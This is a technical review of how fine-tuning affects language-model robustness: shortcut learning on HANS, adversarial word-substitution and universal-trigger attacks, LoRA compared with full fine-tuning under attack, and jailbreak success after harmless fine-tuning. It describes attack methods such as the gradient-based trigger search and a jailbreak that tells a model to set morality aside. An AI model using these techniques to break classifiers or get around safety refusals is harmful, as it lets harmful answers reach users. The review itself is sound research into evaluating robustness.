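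HANS is a test of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. In half of them, the second sentence (the hypothesis) uses only words from the first (the premise) but doesn't follow from it. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT-base, fine-tuned on all 393,000 MNLI pairs, classified about 84% of MNLI test pairs correctly, but on HANS it nearly always answered that the hypothesis followed. When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, the model's accuracy was 0%.

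After fine-tuning, BERT could probably still tell subjects from objects, as HANS requires. McCoy and colleagues cite evidence that BERT can match verbs to their subjects, which depends on this ability, and they think it unlikely that fine-tuning on a much smaller corpus removed it. But BERT rarely needed the ability to fit the MNLI examples. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy did not fall.

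HANS shows that models rely on a cue, but it is not an attack in the usual sense. Nobody searched for a particular model's weaknesses, and swapping subject and object changes the correct answer. The model fails because it does not respond to that change in meaning, whereas TextFooler makes a model change its answer by replacing words without changing the meaning. One shortcut can cause both kinds of error, since an attacker can either add the cue or keep it while changing the meaning.

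In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) suspected that some pre-trained models do better on HANS than others because they learn from the few training pairs that contradict the shortcut. To test this, they took the MNLI pairs in which the hypothesis does not follow and removed those with the most word overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more. With 6.4% removed, most pre-trained models did little better than guessing. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not have this effect, so the missing counterexamples caused the loss, not the smaller training set.

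Longer training also reduced reliance on the shortcut. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs levelled off after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Tu and colleagues found that the model took longer to fit the rare counterexamples than the rest of the data. This complicates the view that fitting the training set too closely makes a model fragile, because here the model had to fit the most unusual training examples to become more robust.

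A small sample may contain no counterexamples to the overlap rule. Based on McCoy and colleagues' count, 1,000 random MNLI pairs would include five or six that support the rule, and about half of such samples would include none that contradict it. A sample of 100,000 would include about 66 counterexamples, but the supporting pairs would still outnumber them eight to one.

### Shortcuts after a few dozen examples

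Two studies varied the amount of fine-tuning data and measured reliance on word overlap. Both turned the task into filling in a blank, so they could also test the models before any fine-tuning. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) reports these accuracies for BERT, where K is the number of training examples per label:

| K | MNLI | HANS, overlap rule right | HANS, overlap rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
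| 0 | 42.0% | 57.5% | 53.1% |
| 16 | 45.6% | 73.2% | 34.4% |
| 32 | 46.9% | 98.3% | 3.3% |
| 128 | 52.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 512 | 61.4% | 100% | 0.1% |

With 32 examples per label, BERT had barely improved on MNLI but relied almost completely on the shortcut. Its answers on HANS went from near-random to one-sided, so it lost little real ability. Before fine-tuning, it was right on about 55% of HANS pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

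Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, found that RoBERTa-large's HANS accuracy fell gradually as they added data, from 62.6% before fine-tuning to 54.8% with 512 examples per label, while its MNLI accuracy rose from 51.1% to 84.3%. Changing the number of epochs gave similar results, so they attribute the shortcut to the number of examples, not the number of updates.

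Within this range, more data made the models rely more on the shortcut. Over a wider range, the trend may reverse. With a new classification layer, RoBERTa-large scored 52.6% on HANS after Utama and colleagues trained it on about 1,500 MNLI pairs, and 77.1% after Tu and colleagues trained it on all 393,000. The two groups trained the model differently, so it is uncertain how much of the gap comes from the extra data. But the pattern makes sense if a model learns the shortcut quickly and needs many more examples to learn the exceptions. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) uses this order of learning. It treats a model trained on only a small part of the data as a stand-in for one that relies on biases, then uses it to train a less biased model.

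Utama and colleagues treated the problem as catastrophic forgetting and penalised changes from the pre-trained weights. Accuracy on HANS recovered from 54.8% to 60.2%, but accuracy on MNLI fell by 1.6 points. A similar penalty hardly helped Dong and colleagues' models against synonym attacks, so a model that relies less on word overlap may not resist those attacks much better.

### Checking numbers in claims

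*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) reports a far larger loss after fine-tuning on a small dataset. The models read a claim and a passage of evidence and judge whether the claim is true. The training set has 931 true and 2,434 false claims from QuanTemp, a collection of real claims. Aarnes and Setty then altered the numbers in the claims. Some changes kept the value, such as writing "3.5%" in words. Others made a true claim false by changing the value, adding a minus sign or replacing the digits with # symbols.

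They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, with a form of LoRA. The table shows accuracy on claims that were true before any alteration.

| Model | Unaltered | Altered but still true | Altered to be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no fine-tuning | 86.4% | 84.9% | 62.8% |
| Fine-tuned on original claims only | 95.8% | 95.8% | 8.7% |
| Fine-tuned on original and altered claims | 93.2% | 91.4% | 97.7% |

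Fine-tuning on the original claims made the model better at recognising true claims but much worse at noticing when a number no longer matched the evidence. The fine-tuned model did worse than the untuned one on all six kinds of alteration that made a claim false. For example, when Aarnes and Setty replaced a number with a random one of the same length, the fine-tuned model was 12.5% accurate and the untuned one 87.0%.

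The comparison slightly overstates the untuned model's accuracy, because Aarnes and Setty left out answers that did not follow the required format. Up to about 18% of the untuned model's answers on these claims were left out for this reason. Counting them all as errors would lower its accuracy to roughly 52%, still six times the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

The fine-tuned model correctly rejected 96.8% of the claims that were false to begin with, so it had not simply learned to answer "true". Aarnes and Setty conclude that it learned to confirm the surface form of a claim instead of checking it against the evidence. They argue that its training data lacked plausible claims with a wrong number, much as MNLI has few pairs that contradict the overlap rule. The experiment does not identify which cue the model used. It could be the style of the claim, the words it shares with the evidence, or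 something else.

Someone spreading false statistics could exploit this weakness without any search, by changing the number in a true claim. The model would accept the altered claim about nine times out of ten. But the study does not show that the small dataset caused the weakness, because Aarnes and Setty did not vary its size and ran each configuration only once. Training on more claims of the same kind might have reinforced the shortcut.

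Training on altered claims did not teach the model to compare numbers in general either. Aarnes and Setty also tested the models on VitaminC, where the claim stays the same and the number in the evidence changes. The model trained on both original and altered QuanTemp claims scored 78.4% on this test, below the untuned model's 91.0%. For example, it wrongly accepted "$24.9 million" as support for a claim of more than $25 million. It had apparently learned to check whether two numbers were close, which was enough for the altered claims in its training data. Adding VitaminC examples to the training data raised accuracy to about 98% on both tests.

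### Attacks that work through the cue

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, give clearer evidence that attackers can succeed by adding a cue. They looked for a trigger, a short sequence of words that causes the same error on almost any input. The search starts with a placeholder such as "the", and repeats three steps:

1. Put the current trigger in front of a batch of inputs and compute the average gradient of the loss for the wrong label that the attacker wants.
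2. For each position in the trigger, use the gradient to estimate which words in the vocabulary would lower that loss most.
3. Try the best candidates on the batch and keep those that work.

Adding the single word "nobody" to the front of SNLI hypotheses reduced one model's accuracy from 89.5% to 0.03% on pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise. "Nobody" acts as a negation and could change the hypothesis's meaning, but "championship", which is not a negation, also reduced the same model's accuracy to 0.83%. Wallace and colleagues found that the triggers matched known biases in SNLI, whose training set has about 550,000 pairs. The models were older than BERT, so the figures may not hold for fine-tuned language models.

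An attacker may be able to choose trigger words from the training data without using a model to search for them. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022) targeted a classifier that flags unfair clauses in terms of service. The attackers picked the eight words most strongly associated with a label in the training data and inserted them into unfair clauses. These words worked less well than optimised triggers, but people found them harder to spot. Because the words were chosen from the training data alone, the attack's success ties the model's errors directly to correlations in that data. *MINIMAL* (2021) similarly reports that the words most informative about a label can serve as triggers.

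These experiments do not test chance cues. The attack on unfair clauses avoided very rare words by weighting each word's association by its frequency, but most chance cues in a small dataset are rare. None of the three studies compared models trained on different amounts of data. An experiment could test for chance cues by training models on nested subsets and checking whether the substitutes that flip labels are words that happened to occur with only one label in the subset.

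### Predictive features that more data does not remove

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that models can be fragile even when they have not learned chance correlations. They attribute adversarial examples to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label well across the data distribution but that a small perturbation can reverse. People usually cannot perceive these patterns in an image.

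One of their experiments shows that such features carry real information. They altered images slightly until a model assigned them to a different class, relabelled them with that class, and trained a new model on the result. To a person, a dog relabelled "cat" in this way still looks like a dog. Yet the new model did well on ordinary images, so the small alterations must also help predict the class in unaltered images. In another experiment, they built a dataset that kept only robust features, and a model trained on it in the ordinary way had some resistance to attack.

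This explanation can apply to datasets of any size. "Seaside" predicts sentiment only in the sample, so new reviews would show that the pattern doesn't hold. But a non-robust feature also predicts the label in new images, so more examples from the same source would only confirm the pattern. If text classifiers rely on similar features, this could explain why they can stay fragile even after fine-tuning on very large datasets.

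Other researchers, also working with images, dispute how far this account goes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features are really useful, because if they were, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of these features are small parts of meaningful features, such as a cat's whiskers. According to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), some attacks exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than predictive features. Scarce data could plausibly leave more of these blind spots, but that is conjecture.

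### Training against spurious patterns

Nam, Kim and Jeong (2025), in *Learning from the Undesirable*, start from the small-data explanation. They argue that a language model fine-tuned on limited data tends to memorise spurious patterns, and they try to prevent this by making its representations more stable. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Attach a small set of extra parameters to the model, for example LoRA matrices.
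2. Change these parameters by one step in the direction that raises the training loss, which gives a slightly worse version of the model.
3. Measure the squared difference between the representations of the two versions at every layer.
4. Update the model to reduce the ordinary loss plus a multiple of this difference.

Nam and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, and tested it with five versions of the prompt, such as one with "Problem:" in place of "Question:". The standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the versions was 92.1% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that the model depended less on the prompt's format, one kind of spurious pattern.

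Smaller training sets did not always bring larger gains. After training on about 3,000 general instructions, the method raised the average score on three maths tests from 37.0 to 43.2. After training on LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions, it raised the score from 33.8 to 34.8, still below the 37.9 the model scored before fine-tuning. The two sets differ in content as well as size, so this is weak evidence about the effect of size. Nam and colleagues also did not isolate any particular cue or search for the most harmful wording, so their method may work by making the model more stable in general rather than by removing shortcuts that an attacker could use.

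## Does updating fewer parameters keep a model robust?

Freezing most of a model's weights gives it fewer ways to fit the quirks of a small dataset, and perhaps fewer ways to drift from what it learned in pre-training. If surplus parameters or drift make a model fragile, parameter-efficient fine-tuning should produce more robust models than full fine-tuning. Experiments on text do not show this consistently. In one comparison at nearly equal clean accuracy, LoRA made no difference to robustness, and in another, full fine-tuning usually produced the more robust model.

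### What each method can change

The methods differ in what they train as well as in how much. The table takes a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs as an example. (The 20 prompt vectors are an illustrative choice.)

| Method | What training changes | Numbers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight in the matrix | 589,824 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | Two thin matrices whose product corrects the frozen one | 12,288 |
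| Adapter, 16 dimensions wide | Two small matrices in a new layer | 24,576, plus biases |
| BitFit | The constants added to the layer's outputs | 768 |
| Prompt tuning, 20 vectors | Vectors placed in front of the embedded text | 15,360 for the whole model |

LoRA trains about 2% as many numbers as the full matrix contains. Its two thin matrices, A and B, add a correction BAx, which depends on the input x only through the eight numbers in Ax. The input can therefore change in at least 760 mutually perpendicular directions without affecting the correction.

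Even so, a small number of parameters can do a lot of damage. Suppose a layer's input encodes the tense of a sentence along a single direction u of length 1. A rank-1 correction with A = uᵀ and B = −W₀u turns the layer's output into

W₀x − W₀u⟨u, x⟩,

which is the same for any two inputs that differ only along u. Just 1,536 trained numbers have erased tense from that layer's output. Removing the correction would restore the pre-trained model exactly, but an attacker faces the model with the correction in place. LoRA thus limits the number of directions in which a layer can drift, but not how far it drifts along them.

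### Comparisons under attack

In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three models on IMDB with and without LoRA. Their attack uses the gradient of the loss to find an influential word, lists similar words, and replaces the original with the one that moves the text's embedding furthest along the gradient. It then repeats the search on the altered text.

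| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 770 million parameters | 90.7% | 15.0% | 83.5% |
| T5 with LoRA | 90.5% | 15.4% | 83.1% |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 91.4% | 74.5% | 18.5% |
| OPT with LoRA | 92.3% | 75.2% | 18.6% |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 92.7% | 77.4% | 16.5% |
| OPT with LoRA | 92.0% | 76.5% | 16.8% |

Clean accuracy differs by less than one point within each pair, and the attack success rate by less than 0.4 points. The attack success rate differs far more between T5 and OPT, by about 65 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that LoRA saves memory without reducing robustness. Their results also count against the idea that full fine-tuning makes a model fragile by changing too many weights. However, IMDB has 25,000 training reviews, and a difference might appear with only 500. Some substitutions also garble the text, such as "eventhough"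 for "messed", so the success rates partly reflect unfair changes.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared more methods in *Look Within or Look Beyond?*, using RoBERTa and six test sets from AdvGLUE. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA. Prefix tuning resembles prompt tuning but adds trained vectors at every layer.

| Method | RoBERTa-base, clean | RoBERTa-base, adversarial | RoBERTa-large, clean | RoBERTa-large, adversarial |
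|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 88.7% | 36.6% | 91.4% | 53.8% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 90.0% | 30.9% | 92.5% | 52.3% |
| AdaLoRA | 89.7% | 30.1% | 91.2% | 53.0% |
| Prefix tuning | 86.9% | 34.7% | 91.4% | 55.3% |
| BitFit | 86.7% | 28.2% | 90.7% | 50.3% |

(The adversarial averages for RoBERTa-large come from the scores on the six test sets. Liu and colleagues give averages about 1.7 points higher for every method in the table except prefix tuning, which puts full fine-tuning narrowly first.)

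LoRA had higher clean accuracy than full fine-tuning in both networks but lower accuracy on adversarial text. With RoBERTa-base, the gap on adversarial text was 5.7 points, and more than half of it came from RTE, where full fine-tuning scored 41.8% and LoRA 22.2%. None of the parameter-efficient methods reached 30% on RTE with this network, even though RTE has the smallest training set of these tasks and, under the small-data explanation, freezing weights should help most there. With RoBERTa-large, prefix tuning did best on RTE, at 66.7% against 59.1% for full fine-tuning, so the ranking depends on the network. AdvGLUE is also a fixed set of texts, which may match some of these models' weaknesses better than others.

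Full fine-tuning scored higher than LoRA on an adversarial version of SQuAD because it started from a higher score on the original questions. Liu and colleagues measured F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. With full fine-tuning, RoBERTa-base fell from 89.9 on the original questions to an average of 79.2 on the adversarial sets, a relative loss of 11.9%. With LoRA at rank 8, it fell from 87.0 to 77.3, a loss of 11.1%. The loss was also 11.1% at rank 16 and rose to 11.9% at rank 32, so quadrupling the number of LoRA parameters barely changed the share of performance lost.

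Liu and colleagues also argue from theory that parameter-efficient models are more sensitive to perturbation. When full fine-tuning ends at a minimum, the loss has zero slope in every direction, so a small change v to the weights changes the loss by only about ½vᵀHv, where H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Parameter-efficient training removes the slope only in the directions it can train, so a small change in another direction can raise the loss more steeply. But a change in the opposite direction would lower the loss, so the theory does not show that every perturbation does more harm. The theory also concerns changes to the weights, whereas an attacker changes the input.

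Another part of the same theory favours parameter-efficient methods when data is scarce. It bounds the gap between training and test loss by a multiple of √(k/N), where k is the number of trained parameters and N the number of examples. In Hu and colleagues' set-up, LoRA trains 0.3 million of RoBERTa-base's 125 million parameters, so its bound is about one-twentieth as large as full fine-tuning's. Under this bound, LoRA gains less from each extra example, as Liu and colleagues stress, because it has less error to remove. The bound covers ordinary test inputs, so it supports the idea that training fewer parameters reduces overfitting, but it does not establish that less overfitting makes a model robust.

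Cohen and colleagues disagree with Liu and colleagues. They write that LoRA and similar methods withstand noise and attacks better than full fine-tuning, and cite a 2025 master's thesis by Ajinkya More at Purdue University. Turbal and colleagues got mixed results from models they trained with LoRA, and did not fully fine-tune the same models for comparison.

A parameter-efficient model can also look robust because the attack was too weak. *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (2024) reports that earlier defences suffered from gradient obfuscation when researchers applied them to prompt tuning in image models. Attackers could no longer use the gradients to find damaging changes, but attacks adapted to the defence still worked. A comparison of update methods should therefore supplement gradient-based attacks with ones that do not need gradients, such as TextFooler.

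The answer may also depend on when the attack happens. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness Against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang et al., 2025) reports that LoRA resists backdoors, which an attacker plants through the training data, better than full fine-tuning does, but is more vulnerable to poisoned data meant to harm performance in general. Both results involve tampered training data, so they don't directly show how a model trained on clean data handles altered inputs.

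### Adversarial training with few trainable parameters

Cohen and colleagues' main evidence that the number of trainable parameters matters comes from adversarial training. At each step, they shifted every coordinate of the embedded text by 0.0001 in the direction that raises the loss, then updated the model on the shifted text. They trained DeBERTa-v3 this way on a small subset of Banking77 and compared each model with one trained normally using the same update method. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

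| Test questions | Full fine-tuning | Adapter | BitFit | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.3 | 13.3 | 16.0 | 23.6 |
| Word replaced | 0.9 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 18.8 |
| Word deleted | 0.5 | 9.8 | 12.8 | 18.7 |
| Words swapped | 0.8 | 6.2 | 11.3 | 17.1 |
| Average | 0.9 | 9.7 | 12.8 | 19.6 |

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a small set of trainable parameters focuses the adversarial signal, while full fine-tuning overfits the adversarial examples. But every method gained more on clean questions than on any kind of altered question. LoRA's accuracy rose by 23.6 points on clean questions and 17.1 on swapped ones, widening the gap by 6.5 points. Adversarial training seems mainly to have made these models better at the task, which also raised their accuracy on noisy questions.

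The clean gains suggest another explanation, that the ordinary LoRA, BitFit and adapter models were undertrained. To gain 23.6 points, ordinary LoRA must have scored at most 76.4% on clean questions, whereas BERT-base with LoRA reaches 91.6% on the same task when trained on all the data. The comparison doesn't give an absolute score for full fine-tuning, but if that score was already close to 90%, no method could have raised it by 20 points.

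The training settings make this plausible. Cohen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001. If they trained on 1,000 questions, as in their other Banking77 experiments with DeBERTa-v3, their schedule allowed at most about 740 updates. Their optimiser, AdamW, moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate or less at each update, so no parameter could move much more than 0.07 in total. Full fine-tuning can combine such small movements across every weight in the network, but BitFit can only shift the biases.

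Results for BERT-base also fit this explanation, with large gains where ordinary training had left a lot of room for improvement. On Banking77, adversarial training added 7.0 points with 5% of the data, where ordinary LoRA scored only 36.3%, and 0.2 points with all the data. On IMDB, where LoRA already scored 84.6% with 5% of the data, it added 0.6 points. In a separate test of where to apply the shift, BERT-base with LoRA scored 57.6% after adversarial training on 1,000 Banking77 questions, compared with 72.9% in the main results, so training settings evidently matter a great deal with a dataset this small.

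Undertraining does not explain everything. The ordinary and adversarial versions trained for the same number of epochs, so something about the shifted embeddings must have helped. An experimenter could check whether the ordinary LoRA model already answers all its training questions correctly, in which case it is not undertrained. They could also train it for longer or at a higher learning rate. If that produces most of the 23.6-point gain, the gain has little to do with robustness.

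Other studies also suggest that full fine-tuning can benefit from adversarial training. Dong and colleagues' fully fine-tuned BERT became much more robust with it, though they trained on synonym substitutions and had far more data. Adversarial training also does not always raise parameter-efficient models' accuracy on clean inputs. *Adapters Mixup* (2024) reports that training such text classifiers on both clean and adversarial examples often lowers it.

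### How robustness changes during training

All these comparisons measure robustness once, after training. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) instead attacked image classifiers throughout fine-tuning, in some phases as often as every 50 steps. They started from a vision transformer pre-trained on 14 million images and fine-tuned it with seven methods on five datasets. The attack, PGD, could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range.

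BitFit, LoRA, adapters and full fine-tuning all reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 steps on Caltech256, a collection of about 30,000 photographs in 256 classes. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25% by step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. It fell slightly more slowly with LoRA and adapters than with full fine-tuning or BitFit.

This decline differs from ordinary overfitting, in which accuracy on clean test images would also fall. Li and colleagues think the model first adapts its pre-trained features to the new task, which helps with both clean and attacked images, and later gains a little more clean accuracy by learning the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. The dataset stays the same, so the decline depends on how long the model trains, not on how many examples it has. Still, a developer who trains for many epochs to make up for a small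 dataset could make the problem worse.

Li and colleagues compared the methods by plotting the clean accuracy and robustness of each saved version of a model. They kept the versions that no other version beat on both measures and calculated the area under the resulting curve, which is larger when the trade-off is better.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | Bird species | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
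| BitFit | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapter | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| IA³ | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Output layer only | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

(Compacter is a more compact kind of adapter, and IA³ learns factors that rescale the network's activations.)

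BitFit gave the best trade-off on the two CIFAR datasets and Compacter on the other three. Full fine-tuning was below average on all five, which supports the idea that changing every weight does some harm. But it beat both LoRA and ordinary adapters on Caltech256, and it also beat ordinary adapters on the bird photographs.

The results for training only the output layer are harder to reconcile with the capacity argument. This method leaves the pre-trained features intact, yet its trade-off was worse than that of full fine-tuning on every dataset. If free parameters and drift were the main causes of fragility, its trade-off should have been among the best. Li and colleagues suggest that freezing the whole network keeps it from adapting enough, while updating all of it destabilises its robustness.

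Li and colleagues also offer a simple model of why full fine-tuning might be worse, but it contains an error, so the experiments are better evidence. In the model, each input has d features that are weakly related to the label. Pre-training gives each feature a weight of 1/d, and fine-tuning adds another 1/d to k of them. They calculate that 99% accuracy requires each feature to have a strength of at least 2.33/√(k + d), so training more weights would let the model rely on weaker, more fragile features. With full fine-tuning, k equals d and every weight doubles. This changes no predictions, so the requirement should remain 2.33/√d, but their formula lowers it to 2.33/√(2d).

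The fine-tuning methods ranked differently on robustness to natural changes in the images. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on one style of image, such as clip art, and tested them on others. Full fine-tuning did best, averaging 73% accuracy, and training only the output layer did worst, at 61%. Robustness to new styles levelled off after its peak instead of falling sharply. Kumar and colleagues had found the opposite ranking on most of their shifted image sets, so the effect of freezing features on natural shifts also seems to depend on the pre-trained model and the task.

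The rankings for images do not carry over directly to text. BitFit gave the best trade-off on CIFAR, but with both sizes of RoBERTa it did worse on AdvGLUE than LoRA, AdaLoRA, prefix tuning or full fine-tuning. Tiny pixel changes also resemble shifts in a text model's embeddings more than they resemble synonym substitutions. The decline in robustness during training may not carry over either. Tu and colleagues found that BERT kept getting better at HANS for several epochs after its ordinary accuracy levelled off, though HANS tests reliance on a shortcut and involves no attacker. Since methods can reach their peak robustness at different times, researchers testing text models should attack each one at several points in training and compare versions with equal clean accuracy.

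## Why do chat models refuse less reliably after harmless fine-tuning?

Unlike a classifier, a chat model can fail by giving a harmful answer when it should have refused. Developers teach it to refuse after pre-training, usually by fine-tuning it on examples of good replies and then on human preferences between replies. Further fine-tuning can therefore weaken behaviour that earlier fine-tuning added, whereas in a classifier the main worry is losing features learned in pre-training. Several experiments have found that even harmless data can weaken refusals. The effect ranges from barely measurable to severe, and the number of examples does not explain the range.

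For chat models, the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer when an attacker tries to get around the model's refusals. A prompt written for this purpose is called a jailbreak. Researchers usually have another model judge whether an answer is harmful. Comparing the attack success rate with how often the model answers plain harmful requests helps show whether fine-tuning weakened refusals in general or only resistance to attack.

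### A small rise after four harmless datasets

Pandey, Simko and colleagues (*Accidental Vulnerability*, 2025) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, on six datasets. Four datasets were harmless, and two paired harmful requests with answers that complied. The researchers then ran three automated attacks on each model using 80 harmful requests, and separately tested 400 harmful requests without an attack.

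| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Attack success rate | Harmful answers to plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.8% | 17.0% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 52,002 | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Electrical engineering | 1,131 | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| Law | 500 | 21.7% | 17.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 476 | 21.7% | 17.8% |
| First harmful set | 4,948 | 42.5% | 57.0% |
| Second harmful set | 4,994 | 61.7% | 62.3% |

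The attack success rate rose after training on each of the harmless datasets, but by less than three percentage points. The largest rise amounts to seven more successes in 240 tests (three attacks on each of 80 requests). On plain requests, the largest rise was three more harmful answers out of 400. In two other chat models, tested with one of the attacks, the success rate rose by at most 1.2 points.

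Changes this small could be noise. Pandey and colleagues also ran a different attack, on the embedded prompt, every 50 steps during training. Its success rate against the law model rose from 62.5% to about 71% by step 300, then fell to 57.5% by step 500. The three main attacks were weak, succeeding against the original model hardly more often than plain requests did. Stronger attacks might have revealed a larger loss of resistance.

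Pandey and colleagues did not test the effect of dataset size. Attack success rose most after fine-tuning on the two smallest harmless datasets, which fits the small-data explanation, but it rose less with the engineering set than with Alpaca, which has 46 times as many examples. The datasets also differ in subject, and the larger rises differ from the smaller ones by only three or four successful attacks.

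They tested 13 properties of the text instead, including length, readability, sentiment, toxicity, variety of vocabulary, and the similarity between prompts and replies. Six correlated with attack success. For example, attacks succeeded more often after training on data with longer replies, more toxic language, or less varied vocabulary in the replies. Much of this reflects the difference between harmful and harmless data. Replies in the two harmful datasets averaged 123 and 374 tokens, compared with 46 to 65 in the Alpaca, engineering and law sets. The pattern is less clear among the harmless datasets. The law prompts were less toxic than Alpaca's, yet the law model became slightly easier to attack.

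The reported p-values also make the evidence look stronger than it is. For reply length, the correlation is 0.71 with a p-value of 0.0009, which matches a calculation that treats all 18 pairs of dataset and attack as independent observations. But three attacks on the same model are not independent. With one observation for each of the six datasets, a correlation of that size would have a p-value above 0.1.

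The causal analysis has the same weakness. It estimates how much of each property's effect passes through drift, the change in the model's representations from one checkpoint to the next. For toxic prompts, the estimated total effect is 0.88, of which 0.82 passes through drift. However, Pandey and colleagues never changed one property of a dataset while holding the others fixed, so anything else that distinguishes the harmful datasets could produce the same estimates. They also interpret an estimate of 0.84 as a direct effect of toxic replies, although its p-value is 0.59. The analysis is more useful for forming hypotheses about harmful data than for explaining what makes harmless data risky.

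### The same questions with different answers

Schaffelder and Gatt found a much larger effect in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025). They started from Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 harmless questions and tasks with human-written answers, and had language models write new answers. They then used LoRA to fine-tune the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1 separately on each set of answers, for three passes over the data. A judge model scored the replies to harmful requests from 1 (safe) to 5 (detailed and harmful). The table shows the share of replies that scored 4 or 5.

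| Who wrote the training answers | 8B, plain requests | 8B, jailbreaks | 70B, plain requests | 70B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.3% | 38.0% | 5.5% | 14.1% |
| People | 47.2% | 54.5% | 23.7% | 48.4% |
| One small model | 3.9% | 66.3% | 7.7% | 64.1% |
| Several small models | 2.1% | 59.4% | 1.9% | 39.6% |
| One medium model | – | – | 5.9% | 21.9% |
| Several medium models | – | – | 4.5% | 28.8% |
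| One large model | – | – | 3.5% | 30.1% |
| Several large models | – | – | 6.0% | 50.8% |

After training on the human-written answers, the 8B model gave harmful answers to nearly half of the plain requests. After training on model-written answers to the same questions, it did so at most 3.9% of the time. The number of examples was almost the same, so it cannot explain the difference. But many of the harmful answers were of little use. The model trained on human-written answers averaged 2.8 out of 5 for quality on these requests, compared with 4.95 for the original model.

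Every fine-tuned model was easier to jailbreak than its original, but the 8B model weakened least when trained on human-written answers. The 70B model was harder to jailbreak when its training answers came from several small models instead of one, but easier when they came from several medium or large models instead of one. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that answers from several large models give conflicting signals because they reflect different safety rules, but they did not test this. On requests without a jailbreak, three of the six 70B models trained on model-written answers gave fewer harmful answers than the original, though only one of these improvements was statistically significant. The judge was itself a Llama-3.1 model, and no human raters checked its scores.

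### Training on mathematics and programming

In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on either mathematical reasoning or programming. At each size they used both the base model, which has only been pre-trained, and the Chat version, which has also been trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful replies.

Asante and colleagues first tested the models on adversarial versions of SST-2, MNLI and QQP. Fine-tuning increased the drop in accuracy from clean to adversarial text in 17 of 24 comparisons, including 10 of the 12 with Chat models. The size and direction of the change varied a lot. Training the 7B Chat model on mathematics raised the drop on SST-2 from 22.1 to 36.5 points but cut the drop on QQP from 34.5 to 8.0. They report these drops without the clean accuracies, so some of the changes may reflect how well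 each model did on clean text.

For the second test, they described an immoral act, told the model to set morality aside, and asked whether the act was wrong. The table shows how often each model answered "not wrong".

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After mathematics | After programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 10.2% | 91.8% | 32.2% |
| Base, 13B | 22.3% | 31.1% | 42.2% |
| Chat, 7B | 45.1% | 99.4% | 89.9% |
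| Chat, 13B | 38.3% | 90.1% | 84.1% |

The error rate rose in all eight fine-tuned models, and in most of them it rose a lot. These figures do not measure refusals, though, because judging an act is different from helping someone commit it. A model that answered "not wrong" to everything would have a 100% error rate even if it were no more responsive to the jailbreak. Running the same prompts on harmless acts, and on immoral acts without the jailbreak, would help distinguish a general tendency to answer "not wrong" from a greater response to the jailbreak.

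Fine-tuning also raised the error rates of the base models, which had no refusal training to lose, so the loss of such training cannot be the whole explanation. The results do not show the effect of scarce data, because Asante and colleagues did not vary the number of training examples.

### Overfitting, forgetting and shallow refusals

There is little evidence that overfitting explains these results. Pandey and colleagues stopped training once the loss reached 1.3, which means the model typically assigned each correct token a probability of about 27%. A model that had memorised its training replies would have a loss near zero. In Schaffelder and Gatt's experiment, models trained on the same questions the same number of times had very different refusal rates.

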